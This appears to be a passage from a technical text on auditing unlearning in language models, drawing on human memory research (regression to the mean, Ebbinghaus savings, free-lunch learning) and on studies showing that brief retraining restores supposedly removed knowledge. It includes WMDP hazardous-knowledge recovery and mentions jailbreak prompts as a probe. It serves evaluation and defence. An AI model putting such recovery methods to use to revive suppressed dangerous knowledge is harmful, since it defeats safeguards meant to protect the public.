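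A noisy indirect test can make an unlearned model look the same as the never-taught reference even when the two differ. The auditor can check for noise by running the test with two sets of wordings and seeing whether the same facts score high both times. If they do not, the auditor cannot infer much from the scores of individual facts, although the average over all of them may still be informative.

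### Choosing the items that failed

Shanks explains why setting aside the aware people in a group and analysing only the others produces apparent unconscious memory even when none exists. The same problem arises when researchers select single items, which is also common. For example, an experimenter may look for priming only in words that people failed to recognise.

Any score combines a true value with some error. People or items with very low scores tend to have low true values, but they also tend to have had bad luck, and the luck will not repeat itself on another test. Their average therefore moves back towards the mean, which statisticians call regression to the mean. For a test with mean μ and reliability ρ, the expected true score of an item that scored x is

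μ + ρ(x − μ).

If a test has a reliability of 0.5, items that score one standard deviation below the mean have expected true scores only half a standard deviation below it. For example, if a model states its forgotten facts correctly in 30% of wordings on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points between facts, a fact that scored 10% has an expected true rate of 20%. If an auditor reports that the model states this fact 10% of the time and then finds a better result on another test, half of the fact's original 20-point shortfall from the average is expected to be measurement error.

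Shanks simulated 200 people, each with a single memory strength S that averaged 1. A speed test gave each person a score of 100S plus a little noise, in milliseconds, and an awareness test gave 0.3S plus a lot of noise. Nobody in the simulation has any unconscious memory, and a person with S = 0 scores zero on average on both tests. The speed effect was 101 milliseconds across all 200 people, and still 64 among those who scored zero or below on awareness. Memory strength accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the simulated awareness scores, which makes the awareness test very poor but matches the weak correlations in real contextual cueing experiments. As an extreme case, Shanks replaces the awareness test with a coin toss, and the people labeled "unaware" will then show the full speed effect.

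A well-known experiment by Clark and Squire may contain this error. People heard a tone before a puff of air to the eye and learned to blink at the tone. Those who could not answer questions about the timing still learned to blink when the tone and the puff overlapped, but not when a gap separated them. Shanks observed that the correlation between awareness and blinking was near zero in the overlapping condition and about 0.7 in the gap condition. Regression to the mean is strongest when the correlation is weakest, so selecting the unaware people would by itself produce the same pattern. He concedes that this does not explain why the correlations differed, and truly unconscious learning in the overlapping condition would also lower the correlation there.

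The original finding sometimes holds up under better methods. Instead of selecting people, a researcher can fit a line through everyone's scores, correcting for error in the awareness scores, and estimate the indirect effect where true awareness is zero. Klauer, Greenwald and Draine (1998) did this for a set of experiments on flashed words and still found substantial indirect effects without direct ones.

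The choice of wording acts as noise even when a language model is set to print its most probable tokens and so always gives the same reply to the same question, because it may fail with one phrasing and succeed with another. An auditor who picks out facts that failed one question should therefore ask about them again in fresh wordings before calling them unstated. Selection can also make unlearning look more effective than it was. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* (2026) points out that regression to the mean affects high scores too. If a developer targets only facts that the model answered correctly in one wording for unlearning, accuracy in another wording will be lower even if the unlearning did nothing. The developer can measure the size of this drop on retained facts chosen by the same rule.

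### One memory strength or two

Even if a researcher avoids all these errors and the dissociation is real, it may still come from a single memory. A single dissociation, in which a treatment changes the result of one test but not another, is easier to explain this way because the unchanged test may just be insensitive. A double dissociation has a reputation as stronger evidence because one treatment changes only the result of test A and another changes only the result of test B, so neither test is simply less sensitive than the other.

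Dunn and Kirsner (1988) showed that a single underlying quantity can produce even this pattern. For example, if memory strength runs from 0 to 10, scores on test A might rise until strength reaches 5 and then stay at their ceiling, while scores on test B stay at the floor until strength reaches 5 and then rise. A treatment that raises strength from 2 to 5 would improve only A, and one that raises it from 5 to 8 would improve only B, even though both treatments act on the same quantity.

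They proposed looking for a reversed association instead, in which the two tests rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. State-trace analysis checks for this by plotting the average score on one test against the average score on the other, with a point for each condition. If a single quantity drives both tests, and each test's score moves in only one direction as that quantity grows, all the points must lie on one curve that only rises or only falls. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* describes the analysis as a check on how many dimensions the results require. The analysis needs more data than an ordinary dissociation. *Interactions of working and long-term memory* (2026) specifies two measures and at least two separate manipulations, because a couple of points will always fit such a curve.

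In Jacoby's experiment with "hot" and "cold", reading a word improved both recognition and identification compared with no study. Producing the word from its opposite improved recognition more than reading did, but identification less. If the two scores are plotted against each other, no curve that only rises or only falls can pass through the points for all three conditions. This seems to count against a single strength as the only influence on both tests, but it does not establish two stores, because Roediger's account explains the same reversal without a second store.

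The single-strength idea does better with amnesia than one might expect. In the model that Berry and Shanks developed with their colleagues, every item has a strength f, which is higher on average if the person has studied it. The same f enters both tests:

recognition evidence = f + noise

identification time = constant − s × f + separate noise

The person calls an item old if the recognition evidence exceeds a threshold. The parameter s sets how much a stronger memory speeds up identification. Berry et al. (2008) showed that the model produces dissociations if the priming task has more noise than recognition.

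Suppose amnesia removes two-thirds of memory strength, and d′ for recognition falls from 1.5 in controls to 0.5 in patients. Guesses about which items are old, based on the recognition evidence, would be right 77% of the time for controls and 60% for patients. Now suppose the standard deviation is five times as large in the identification task. The same memory loss then lowers d′ from 0.3 to 0.1, and the accuracy of the guesses from 56% to 52%. A small experiment would show impaired recognition and no significant difference in priming, although d′ fell by two-thirds on both tests. The model also produces priming for words that people fail to recognise, because noise can push an item with a fairly high f below the recognition threshold.

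Berry, Shanks and colleagues (2012), in *Models of Recognition, Repetition Priming, and Fluency*, compared this model with rivals that have two memory signals, including one with completely independent signals. Berry, Kessels and colleagues (2014) then tested the single-strength model's predictions on amnesic patients, who identified pictures from fragments and judged whether they had seen each one before. Priming was weaker in the patients than in controls, as a loss of one shared strength would imply. Patients also identified the pictures they called old from less complete fragments than the ones they called new, whether or not those judgements were right. Model comparison favoured the single-strength model over two models with separate systems. A single strength could not explain a result in which studying a word for longer improved recognition but reduced priming. Berry, Ward and Shanks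 (2017), in *Does Study Duration Have Opposite Effects on Recognition and Repetition Priming*, accept that robust evidence of this would count against the model.

Defenders of separate systems reply that the single-strength model cannot explain the most severe cases. Hamann and Squire (1997) studied a patient known as E.P., who recognised words no better than chance but showed normal priming. Under the single-strength model, he should have shown no priming if his memory strength was zero. A chance score from one patient could simply mean that the test lacked the power to detect a weak memory, but E.P. took several recognition tests, and a small residue of strength would not easily explain normal priming.

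Some evidence from healthy people supports the same conclusion. In *Intrusive Memories and Voluntary Memory of a Trauma Film*, an interfering task after a distressing film reduced involuntary memories of the film but not deliberate recall. The difference persisted when the experimenters varied or matched three features of the memory tests that might have caused it. They acknowledge that another feature could be responsible, but find the result hard to reconcile with a single memory trace.

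Reber instead defines declarative memory as whatever the inner temporal lobe does and places everything else outside it. He considers this more precise than defining a separate system by its lack of awareness, which requires its defenders to prove that awareness is absent. He acknowledges that a definition by location does not explain how the systems operate differently. It also moves the argument away from test scores, which probably cannot settle it alone.

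An unlearned model could also show a double dissociation, where one unlearning method lowers the accuracy of the model's replies but not that of a probe, and another lowers only the probe's accuracy. Before concluding that the model stores two copies of the fact, an auditor could apply each method at several strengths, plot reply accuracy against probe accuracy, and check whether a single curve fits all the points.

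### The claim an audit needs

For most purposes, an audit only has to establish that some information about the forgotten facts remains, in Deeb and Roger's sense. An indirect test supports this claim if the unlearned model scores higher on it than the never-taught reference does, over enough facts to rule out luck. The auditor does not have to show that the model's replies are at chance, or that the indirect test is more sensitive than the direct one. If the replies also score higher than the reference's, that is further evidence of remaining information. The auditor can ignore most of the disputes among psychologists, because they concern awareness or separate systems.

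Saying that a model knows more than it states is a stronger claim. It requires an indirect task advantage, with the model's replies and indirect scores measured for the same facts on the same scale, which can be d′ or AUROC. The direct test must also have given the model a fair chance to answer. This claim matters to a developer who wants to know whether ordinary questioning would have revealed the problem.

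The claim that a model has a separate hidden store is much larger, and test scores alone can hardly establish it. A regulator deciding whether somebody's address is still in a model doesn't need to know whether such a store exists. Neither does a developer trying to prevent recovery, who instead needs to know which methods bring the address back.

Showing that a fact is gone is also hard, because it depends on a null result. An auditor can only put a limit on what a particular test might have missed. Even with all 400 questions of TOFU's largest forget set in four-choice form, a score at chance has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

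## How fast forgotten material is relearned

Ebbinghaus's relearning test carries over to language models with little change. If he needed L seconds to learn a list and L_t seconds to relearn it after a delay of t, his savings were

Q = (L − L_t) / L.

Savings of 1 mean he still knew the whole list, and savings of 0 mean relearning took as long as learning had. For a model, training steps can replace seconds, but working out how much of the savings comes from the forgotten facts is much harder.

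### Savings in people

Each of Ebbinghaus's lists had eight rows of 13 syllables, and he recited each row until he could reproduce it without a mistake. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated his experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*. Dros, the only subject, spent about 70 hours learning and relearning 69 lists.

| Delay | Ebbinghaus's savings | Dros's savings |
|---|---|---|
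| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

Most forgetting happens early, and what remains fades slowly. After a month, Ebbinghaus could still relearn material with a fifth less effort than he first needed. Two subjects in a German replication saved 26% and 20%.

Thomas Nelson (1978), in *Detecting Small Amounts of Information in Memory*, reported savings for items that people could no longer recognise. This suggests that relearning can detect memories too weak for an ordinary direct test. But Nelson had to select the items that people had failed to recognise, so regression to the mean makes his result weaker evidence that no direct test could have detected those memories.

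Despite this sensitivity, psychologists now seldom use the method. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, summarise the reasons Nelson gave in 1985. People need a lot of practice with nonsense syllables before their learning times settle, so early in an experiment they relearn faster partly because they have become better at the task. Scores are also unreliable when people must recite the material perfectly, since one slip means another trial. Requiring only 50% or 80% correct largely fixes this. Nelson's most serious objection was that researchers cannot say one savings score is twice another unless learning proceeds at a constant rate.

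Relearning speed is also a poor measure of forgetting when the material is very easy. Murre and Dros point out that somebody who learns a row in a single trial will also relearn it in a single trial, however much they forgot. The same would happen with a model that learns a fact in one or two training steps, so an auditor needs a learning rate low enough to spread the learning over more steps.

### When savings equal the share retained

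Murre and Chessa defend the method with a short proof. Suppose that each second of study adds a fixed amount ν to the strength of a memory. Somebody who learns a list in L seconds then reaches a strength of νL. After a delay, a fraction f of that strength is left, and relearning has to make up the difference:

νL = f × νL + νL_t.

Dividing by νL and rearranging gives

(L − L_t) / L = f.

The left side is Ebbinghaus's savings, so savings equal the fraction retained. Both ν and the original strength drop out of the equation, so it makes no difference whether the person learns quickly or slowly, or whether the criterion was 30% or 100% correct. The probability of recall does depend on the original learning, because a list learned better at first loses more percentage points in the same time.

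All of this assumes that memory strength grows linearly with practice, which seems to hold for Ebbinghaus. In another experiment, he repeated lists a fixed number of times and learned them to perfection the next day. This took 1,270 seconds with no earlier repetitions, 863 with 32, and 454 with 64. Each repetition took about 40 seconds and saved about 13 the next day, even when he kept repeating lists well after he knew them. Murre and Chessa predicted these times from his separate figure for savings after a day, without fitting any parameters, and accounted for 99.75% of the variation.

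A model is unlikely to learn at a constant rate during training. Each step raises the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token, so the increases shrink as the model learns the answer. Developers also tend to vary the step size, raising it from a small value to a peak and then reducing it, so step 10 and step 100 provide different amounts of training.

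The curvature can change the savings substantially. If every training step removes the same proportion of the remaining error, and unlearning halves the strength of a fact, the savings equal the number of steps needed to reach half the criterion divided by the number needed to reach the full criterion. The savings are 0.42 with a criterion of 50%, 0.26 with 90%, and 0.15 with 99%. Under the straight-line assumption, they would be 0.5 in all three cases.

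Learning can also happen in stages. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped when the model mastered the next level. The waiting time grew in proportion to m^(ℓ+1), where ℓ is the level and m is the number of ways the grammar can expand each symbol. With m at 6, each level takes about six times as long as the one before. Suppose a model spends 150 steps on such a plateau and then learns its facts in the last 50. If unlearning returns it to the end of the plateau, relearning takes 50 steps instead of 200, so the savings are 0.75 even though the model may retain none of the facts.

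Savings can help to show that some of the knowledge remains if there is a suitable model to compare with, but an auditor should not read savings of 0.4 as meaning that 40% of it remains.

### Savings after an instruction to forget

Hupbach and Olcaysoy Okten (2026), in *When does the forgetting of trait-implying behaviors affect subsequent person impressions?*, combined relearning with instructed forgetting. People saw 24 faces, each with a sentence about the person's behaviour, such as waiting 90 minutes for a dinner order without complaining. After each one, they saw an instruction to remember or forget it. They then studied a trait word for every face. Half of the words matched the trait the behaviour implied, and half were its opposite. "Savings" here means better recall of the matching words after equal study, rather than time saved.

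The 119 participants recalled more of the matching words, and the instruction to forget did not change this advantage. The evidence favoured no difference over a difference by about 100 to 1. In a separate group of 49 people, the same instruction did reduce recall of the behaviours.

The two tests measured memory for different things, although the result looks like a memory that survives in relearning after recall has declined. People infer a trait while they read the sentence, before they see the word "forget", and they can remember "patient" but forget the story about the dinner. The savings therefore cannot be treated as hidden memory of the behaviour itself under Shanks and St. John's information criterion. The forget instruction also affected the impression of the person. When Hupbach and Olcaysoy Okten asked another 98 people to predict what each person would do in future, the instruction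 made them rate behaviour that matched the trait as less likely.

The control in this experiment would work well for models. An auditor could teach one copy of an unlearned model that Basil's father was a florist and another copy that he was a baker, using the same wording and number of steps. If the model learns "florist" more easily, and the reference model that was never taught the fact shows no such difference, the unlearned model retains some information about the true answer. Unusual difficulty in learning "florist" would also reveal the answer, since an over-suppressed answer still counts as information under Deeb and Roger's definition.

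### Relearning in unlearned models

By 2024, several groups had noticed that brief fine-tuning could restore what unlearning had apparently removed, including Lynch and colleagues (2024) in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* and Lo, Barez and Cohen (2024) in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) systematically studied when this happens. They call forgetting reversible if relearning brings the score on the forget set almost back to its original level, and catastrophic if the score on the retain set also collapses.

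Their main experiments used paper abstracts and computer code with the open model Yi-6B, which originally scored 78.9% on the forget set. In one, they sent the model 100 unlearning requests in a row using gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without the retain term, and its score fell to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on data from three sources, in amounts from a tenth of the forget set's size up to its full size. The table gives the resulting accuracy on the forget set.

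| Amount of relearning data | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Retraining the model on a tenth of the forgotten material restored most of the lost accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 0.03% or less with each of the gentler methods, which were compressing the weights to four bits, rewording the inputs, adding a jailbreak prompt and showing the model five examples from the forget set. Relearning can therefore reveal far more residual knowledge than repeated questioning.

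Training on the full amount of unrelated text raised accuracy to 65.7%, even though that text cannot have taught the model what was in the forgotten abstracts. The abstracts may still have been in the weights. But the unlearning had also badly damaged the model's performance on everything else, and any working language model can predict much of an abstract or computer program it has never seen. Much of the recovery may therefore come from the model regaining its general ability to predict text. Xu and colleagues compare their relearned models with the original model and not with one that was never trained on the forgotten material, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

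In several other runs, the relearned model did better on the forget set than the original had, scoring up to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning sharpens the relevant features. A simpler explanation is that the model had just been trained again on the texts it was tested on, in which case part of a high score after relearning comes from new learning.

Xu and colleagues also measured how far unlearning had shifted the model's internal activations. The PCA distance is how far the average activation has moved along the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most, averaged over all layers. Centred kernel alignment compares the overall pattern of activations across inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. They also checked whether the dominant direction had turned and measured how sensitive the predictions were to each weight.

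The PCA distance predicted which models would recover. After 100 requests at a low learning rate, accuracy on the forget set was 9% and the distance was about 12. Relearning raised accuracy to 80% and cut the distance to 1.4. At six times that learning rate, accuracy was close to zero and the distance was 133. Relearning brought accuracy to only 2% and left the distance at 105. Before relearning, the two models could hardly have been distinguished by accuracy alone.

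No single distance separates suppression from removal, though, because the scale differs between models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped to 0.1% accuracy with a distance of only 1.8, then recovered to 73% after relearning. Qwen3-14B had a distance of 26 and still scored 75% before any relearning. The distance also measures only how far activations move, and they could move a long way while still carrying the fact in another form.

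RMU gave similar results to gradient ascent. After unlearning at the two lower learning rates, relearning restored accuracy to about 79%, close to the original. After unlearning at the highest rate, relearning raised accuracy from 2.3% to 45.5%.

Xu and colleagues found one case of what they call seemingly irreversible forgetting without collapse. They used a variant of gradient difference that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy fell to 37.8% on the forget set and by about ten points on the retain set. Relearning then raised forget-set accuracy to only 46.9%, but it used retained texts. In their main experiments, relearning from a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. They do not report that test for this model, so its forgetting may still be reversible.

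### What the speed should be compared with

Suppose that a model needed 200 training steps to learn a set of facts about invented authors. A developer unlearns them, and an auditor finds that the model relearns them in 40 steps. By Ebbinghaus's formula the savings are

(200 − 40) / 200 = 0.8,

which looks like proof that most of the knowledge survived.

But during those first 200 steps the model learned much besides the facts. It learned that the questions are about authors, that the answers are full sentences which repeat part of the question, and what sort of parents, prizes and book titles to expect. It learned the same things from the retained authors, and so did the never-taught reference. If the reference needs only 60 steps to learn the forgotten facts, the proper comparison is

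(60 − 40) / 60 = 0.33.

Of the 160 steps that the unlearned model saved, 140 came from familiarity with the format and the domain, and at most 20 came from the facts. Nelson had the same problem with practice at the task. To count as evidence of residual knowledge, a 20-step difference also has to be larger than the variation between repeated runs, which may use different random orders of the training items.

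A familiar text format can greatly help a model relearn forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), which mainly studies recovery from material outside the forget set, reports that text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material restored more of it than text on the same topic did. This held for three unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) shows how to build such a comparison, using speech models. The researchers trained models on German and then on another language until the German was lost, much as happens to a child adopted abroad, and then retrained them on German. Control models that had lost English instead were also trained on German. The first group learned it faster, and because both groups had lost a first language, the advantage had to come from the earlier exposure to German. The researchers then exchanged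 layers between one of these models and a model without the lost language. The advantage shrank most when they exchanged the earliest layers, which process sounds before the model has sorted them into speech units. Nobody had tried to remove German from these models, so the result is little evidence about unlearning methods, but the design would suit an audit.

In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) unlearned 400 of TOFU's questions from Llama2-7B in several ways. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on those questions, along with a reference model that had never been taught them. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, with NPO, or by training them to reply "I don't know" recovered quickly. A model unlearned with the researchers' own method, DareU, recovered more slowly, and the reference model was the slowest of all. DareU uses a classifier that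 predicts whose data a reply came from, and rewards the model for replies that the classifier does not trace to the forgotten authors.

We would expect this order if all the unlearned models had kept some knowledge, but the way gains were measured also makes it more likely. Lu and colleagues scored replies by the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in them in the right order. They then plotted each model's gain from its own starting point, and these starting points differed widely. The reference scored 0.38 before relearning because a fluent wrong answer shares many words with the right one. The gradient ascent model scored zero because all its replies were gibberish, and the "I don't know" model scored 0.03. Each of these two could gain about 0.35 or more just by returning to ordinary sentences. DareU's model started at 0.41, close to the reference, so its faster recovery is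 better evidence of residual knowledge than the steeper curves of the other unlearned models.

### Slow relearning without removal

Relearning can also be slow for reasons that have nothing to do with the facts. Dros's savings after 31 days were only 4%, far below everyone else's. Over the 75 days of the experiment, the time he needed to learn a new list increased by nearly three seconds a day, perhaps from fatigue or because the earlier lists interfered. He learned the 31-day lists near the beginning and relearned them after he had become slower. When Murre and Dros corrected for this, the savings rose to 14%.

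A model can become a slower learner too. Luo and colleagues mention earlier findings that large weights can make a network less able to learn anything new. A developer could also deliberately train a model to resist fine-tuning. In both cases, relearning takes more steps even though the facts may still be in the model. Slow relearning is therefore not good evidence of removal if the unlearning method was optimised to produce it.

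General damage to a model can make a relearning test overstate or understate residual knowledge. If the damage is moderate, the model recovers quickly with any sensible training, and the recovery looks like residual knowledge. If it is severe, the model cannot learn at all, and the facts appear to be permanently gone. In Xu and colleagues' most aggressive run with gradient ascent, accuracy on the forget set was still only 2% after relearning. But accuracy on a five-choice test of common sense had also fallen from 73% to 20%, the level expected from guessing, and it stayed there. The run may well have destroyed the facts, but it also destroyed nearly everything else the model had learned.

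The remedy for both problems is to have the same model learn some fresh facts of the same kind, for example about new invented authors. Suppose the unlearned model takes 90 steps to relearn the forgotten facts, while the never-taught reference takes 60. Its savings relative to the reference are

(60 − 90) / 60 = −0.5,

so the unlearning appears to have removed the facts and more. Now suppose that the unlearned model needs 135 steps for the fresh facts and the reference again needs 60. The two sets are equally hard for the reference, but the unlearned model learns the forgotten set faster than the fresh one, with savings of

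(135 − 90) / 135 = 0.33.

The model had become sluggish in general, and this had hidden the savings.

This control fails if the developer's training slows learning only for facts about Basil. The auditor would then find that the model was slow to learn about Basil, which reveals whom the developer wanted it to forget, but not necessarily his father's job. Teaching "florist" to one copy and "baker" to another would help, because both answers are about Basil and the developer's training would slow both equally.

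### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

If ordinary unlearning leaves the old knowledge in the weights, a developer might do better to start with new weights. The usual way is distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unwanted abilities pass from teacher to student.

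The researchers began with an idealised case in which the teacher was a model that had never been taught the unwanted ability. One student started from the weights of a model that had the ability, and another started from random weights. Both learned to imitate the teacher until their output probabilities almost matched the teacher's. The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on the unwanted material. The student that had started from the old weights picked up the ability rapidly, while the one that had started from random weights learned it slowly, at about the same rate as the teacher.

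This experiment avoids the main weakness of the comparisons in Lu's study. The two students gave nearly the same outputs before relearning, so neither started out more fluent or with a lower score. Their different speeds had to come from something in the weights that was not visible in the outputs. The result also counts against any method that adjusts only a model's replies, because a model that closely imitated the never-taught reference still relearned at a different speed.

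In practice a developer doesn't have a teacher that was never taught the unwanted abilities, but can use an unlearned model instead. Lee and colleagues found that a student with random weights learned the wanted behaviour from such a teacher without learning the unwanted abilities. Training a student from random weights takes a lot of compute, so they also propose a compromise called UNDO. It adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and trains that copy to imitate the unlearned model. The noise breaks up some of the old structure, but the copy still has less to learn than a student with random weights. They report that UNDO also made unlearning harder to reverse on WMDP.

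So a model can relearn forgotten material almost as slowly as one that was never taught it, at least when most or all of the old weights are gone. The experiments tested broad abilities, however, and a single fact may behave differently. A fresh student also learns whatever the teacher's outputs contain. If NPO has pushed "florist" far below every other occupation, a student trained on the full list of probabilities will learn to do the same. It might then relearn the fact no faster than the reference, even though the low probability would still reveal the answer.

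## Retraining on some facts and testing others

A model that relearns a fact quickly may have kept part of it, or may just have learned it well from retraining data that contain the answer. An auditor can rule out the second explanation by leaving the tested facts out of the retraining. Suppose a developer has made a model forget ten invented authors. The auditor retrains it on facts about nine of them, then asks what the father of the tenth, Basil, did for a living. If the model answers "florist", it either guessed or still had the answer in its weights, because the retraining data didn't contain it. The auditor also doesn't have to decide how few training steps count as fast relearning.

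This test works only if retraining on some forgotten facts revives others. It is not obvious why it would, since facts about the other nine authors do not imply that Basil's father was a florist. Part of the explanation is that a network stores many associations in the same weights.

### Free-lunch learning

Hinton and Sejnowski (1986) trained a neural network on a set of associations, degraded its performance by training it on other material, and then retrained it on part of the original set. Its performance on the rest of the set improved too. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, reported that even training on an entirely new task can temporarily revive performance on an old one.

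They explain this geometrically, treating the network's weights as the coordinates of a point. The network performs task A perfectly at one point, and forgetting moves it away in a random direction. Training on a new task C then moves it towards a third point. With thousands of weights, a random direction is almost certainly nearly at right angles to the line from A to C, so a step towards C also reverses a little of the earlier movement and brings the network closer to A.

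Harvey and Stone trained a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs on 100 pairs of patterns. They disturbed its weights, either with random noise or by training it on five other pairs, and then trained it on five new pairs. After one pass through the new pairs, performance on the original 100 had improved in 65% of the 380 runs disturbed by noise and 63% of the 380 runs disturbed by training. After five passes, the share for runs disturbed by training had dropped below half. They counted how often performance improved, not by how much. Hinton suggested to them that the effect might not involve memory, because training on new patterns could make the outputs less extreme, which lowers the average squared error.

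Stone, Hunkin and Hornby (2001) found a related effect in people. Their participants learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard, forgot some of them over time, and then relearned part of the layout. Relearning that part improved their memory for the letters they had not practised again. Participants in a control condition, who learned something new instead, recovered less. Stone later called the effect free-lunch learning.

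In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) worked out the mathematics for linear networks. The smallest case has two weights. The network multiplies each of two input numbers by its weight and adds the results. Fact 1 has the input (1, 0), fact 2 has the input (0.8, 0.6), and each has its own target output. The weights initially give both targets exactly. If random drift then adds a to the first weight and b to the second, the output is wrong by a for fact 1 and by 0.8a + 0.6b for fact 2.

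Relearning fact 2 moves the weights by the shortest route to a point where its error is zero. This means subtracting (0.8a + 0.6b) × (0.8, 0.6) from them, and the error on fact 1 becomes

a − 0.8 × (0.8a + 0.6b) = 0.36a − 0.48b.

If a and b are independent, with mean zero and variance s², the expected squared error on fact 1 was s² before relearning. Afterwards it is

(0.36² + 0.48²) × s² = 0.36s²,

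or 36% of what it was. The two inputs overlap, so drift that makes one output too high usually makes the other too high as well, and correcting one partly corrects the other. Relearning can also do harm. If a happens to be zero, fact 1 was still intact and gets worse. Relearning fact 2 helps for about 69% of the directions in which the weights could drift.

Stone and Jupp's result implies that in larger networks with n weights and randomly chosen inputs, relearning n₂ associations removes a fraction n₂/n of the expected squared error on the others. Relearning 90 associations removes 90% of this error in a network with 100 weights and 9% in one with 1,000. The improvement also becomes more certain as the sets of associations grow. Jupp and Stone (2008) proved in *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks* that the chance of harming the remaining associations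 is at most 4/n₂, or 1% if the network relearns 400.

### Drift, shrinkage and deliberate unlearning

Everything changes if the network forgets in another way. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, considered weights that shrink towards zero instead of drifting. In the two-weight network, suppose both weights lose a tenth of their value. If the targets are d₁ and d₂, the outputs fall short by 0.1d₁ and 0.1d₂. Relearning fact 2 adds 0.1d₂ × (0.8, 0.6) to the weights, which raises the output for fact 1 by 0.08d₂. Its error is then

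−0.1d₁ + 0.08d₂.

If the two targets are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the expected squared error on fact 1 rises by 64%, because the correction contains the answer to fact 2, which is unrelated to the answer to fact 1. In a network with 100 weights and two sets of 50 associations, Stone and Jupp's formula implies that relearning one set doubles the error on the other. This harm depends on the answers being unrelated. If d₁ and d₂ are equal, relearning fact 2 cuts the squared error on fact 1 to 4% of its previous value.

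Reminding people of some items can also harm their memory for others. In part-set cueing, people who see some of the words from a list they have learned usually recall fewer of the remaining words than people who see no cues. Stone and Jupp mention an exception. When people had learned words in a row, they recalled more if the cue words appeared in their original positions than if they appeared in other positions, which fits the keyboard result. Stone and Jupp also acknowledge that some studies of relearning in people found no free lunch, perhaps because the materials and tests varied so much. Cueing happens during recall and need not involve relearning, so it is more like putting some forgotten facts in a model's prompt than retraining the model.

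In unlearning, the developer pushes the weights in a chosen direction, which makes it different from both drift and shrinkage. In the two-weight network, a simple version moves the weights along the sum of the two inputs, (1.8, 0.6), until both outputs are wrong by the same amount c. Relearning fact 2 then reduces the error on fact 1 from c to 0.2c, so the squared error falls to 4% of what it was, compared with 36% under random drift. A push that suppresses many facts in the same way is easier to undo than random damage, because retraining on any of the facts pushes the weights back along the same line.

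Random drift also could not produce much recovery in a large language model. By the n₂/n rule, retraining a model with eight billion weights on 628 facts would remove less than a ten-millionth of the error on other facts. The rule is only a rough guide because language models are not linear and their inputs overlap heavily. But it suggests that if retraining restores a large share of the facts it did not include, the unlearning suppressed them together with the retrained ones.

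*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined the direction in which weights move during recovery, using networks that represent logical clauses. The researchers erased a clause, fine-tuned the network on unrelated clauses, and measured how much of the resulting weight change was parallel to the change made by the erasure. This share was consistently close to 1, so recovery mostly moved the weights back along the same line.

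### Deeb and Roger's experiment

Deeb and Roger set up the test for language models as a contest between a developer and an attacker. The developer makes a model unlearn a set of facts that cannot be inferred from one another. The facts are then split at random into two sets, T and V. The attacker receives the resulting weights and the facts in T, and tries to recover those in V by any means. Deeb and Roger's attack, called retraining on T, fine-tunes the model on T and then tests it on V.

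They used four sets of questions.

| Data set | Content | How the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events of the 20th century | Original training |
| MMLU | Exam questions in ten groups of subjects with little in common | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Randomly generated names and birth years | Fine-tuning |

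The full WMDP was unsuitable because it contains near-duplicates, such as two questions about what the same program does in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. If one were in T and the other in V, retraining on the first would teach the model the answer to the second. Deeb and Roger compared the questions automatically and discarded about three-quarters of the 3,260 on biology and cybersecurity, including many they could probably have kept. For MMLU, they put four subject groups in T and one in V, and used the other five as the retain set. They randomly divided each of the other data sets into five groups of 157 questions, with four in T and one in V.

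Most experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The researchers unlearned the facts with gradient difference, with RMU, or by training the model on wrong answers, and kept each method gentle enough to cost no more than 5% of accuracy on the retain set. The unlearning text consisted of plain sentences, but the retraining and the tests used four-choice questions. They measured the result as

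recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on the three data sets of facts from the model's original training. Harsher unlearning did not help much. On Years, even after RMU was applied so aggressively that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining on T restored high accuracy on V.

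The recovery rate does not subtract guessing, so 88% does not mean that 88% of the knowledge survived. If the original model scores 70% on V and the unlearned model scores 62% after retraining, the recovery rate is 89%. But guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model has recovered 37 of the 45 points above guessing, or 82%. A model with no knowledge would still have a recovery rate of 36%.

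On Random Birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score on V was 31.2%. If the original model could answer nearly every question, complete removal would give a recovery rate of about 31%, so the two methods with low rates may have removed almost everything this test could find. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make unlearning look more robust than it would be on facts from original training, which is a concern for TOFU.

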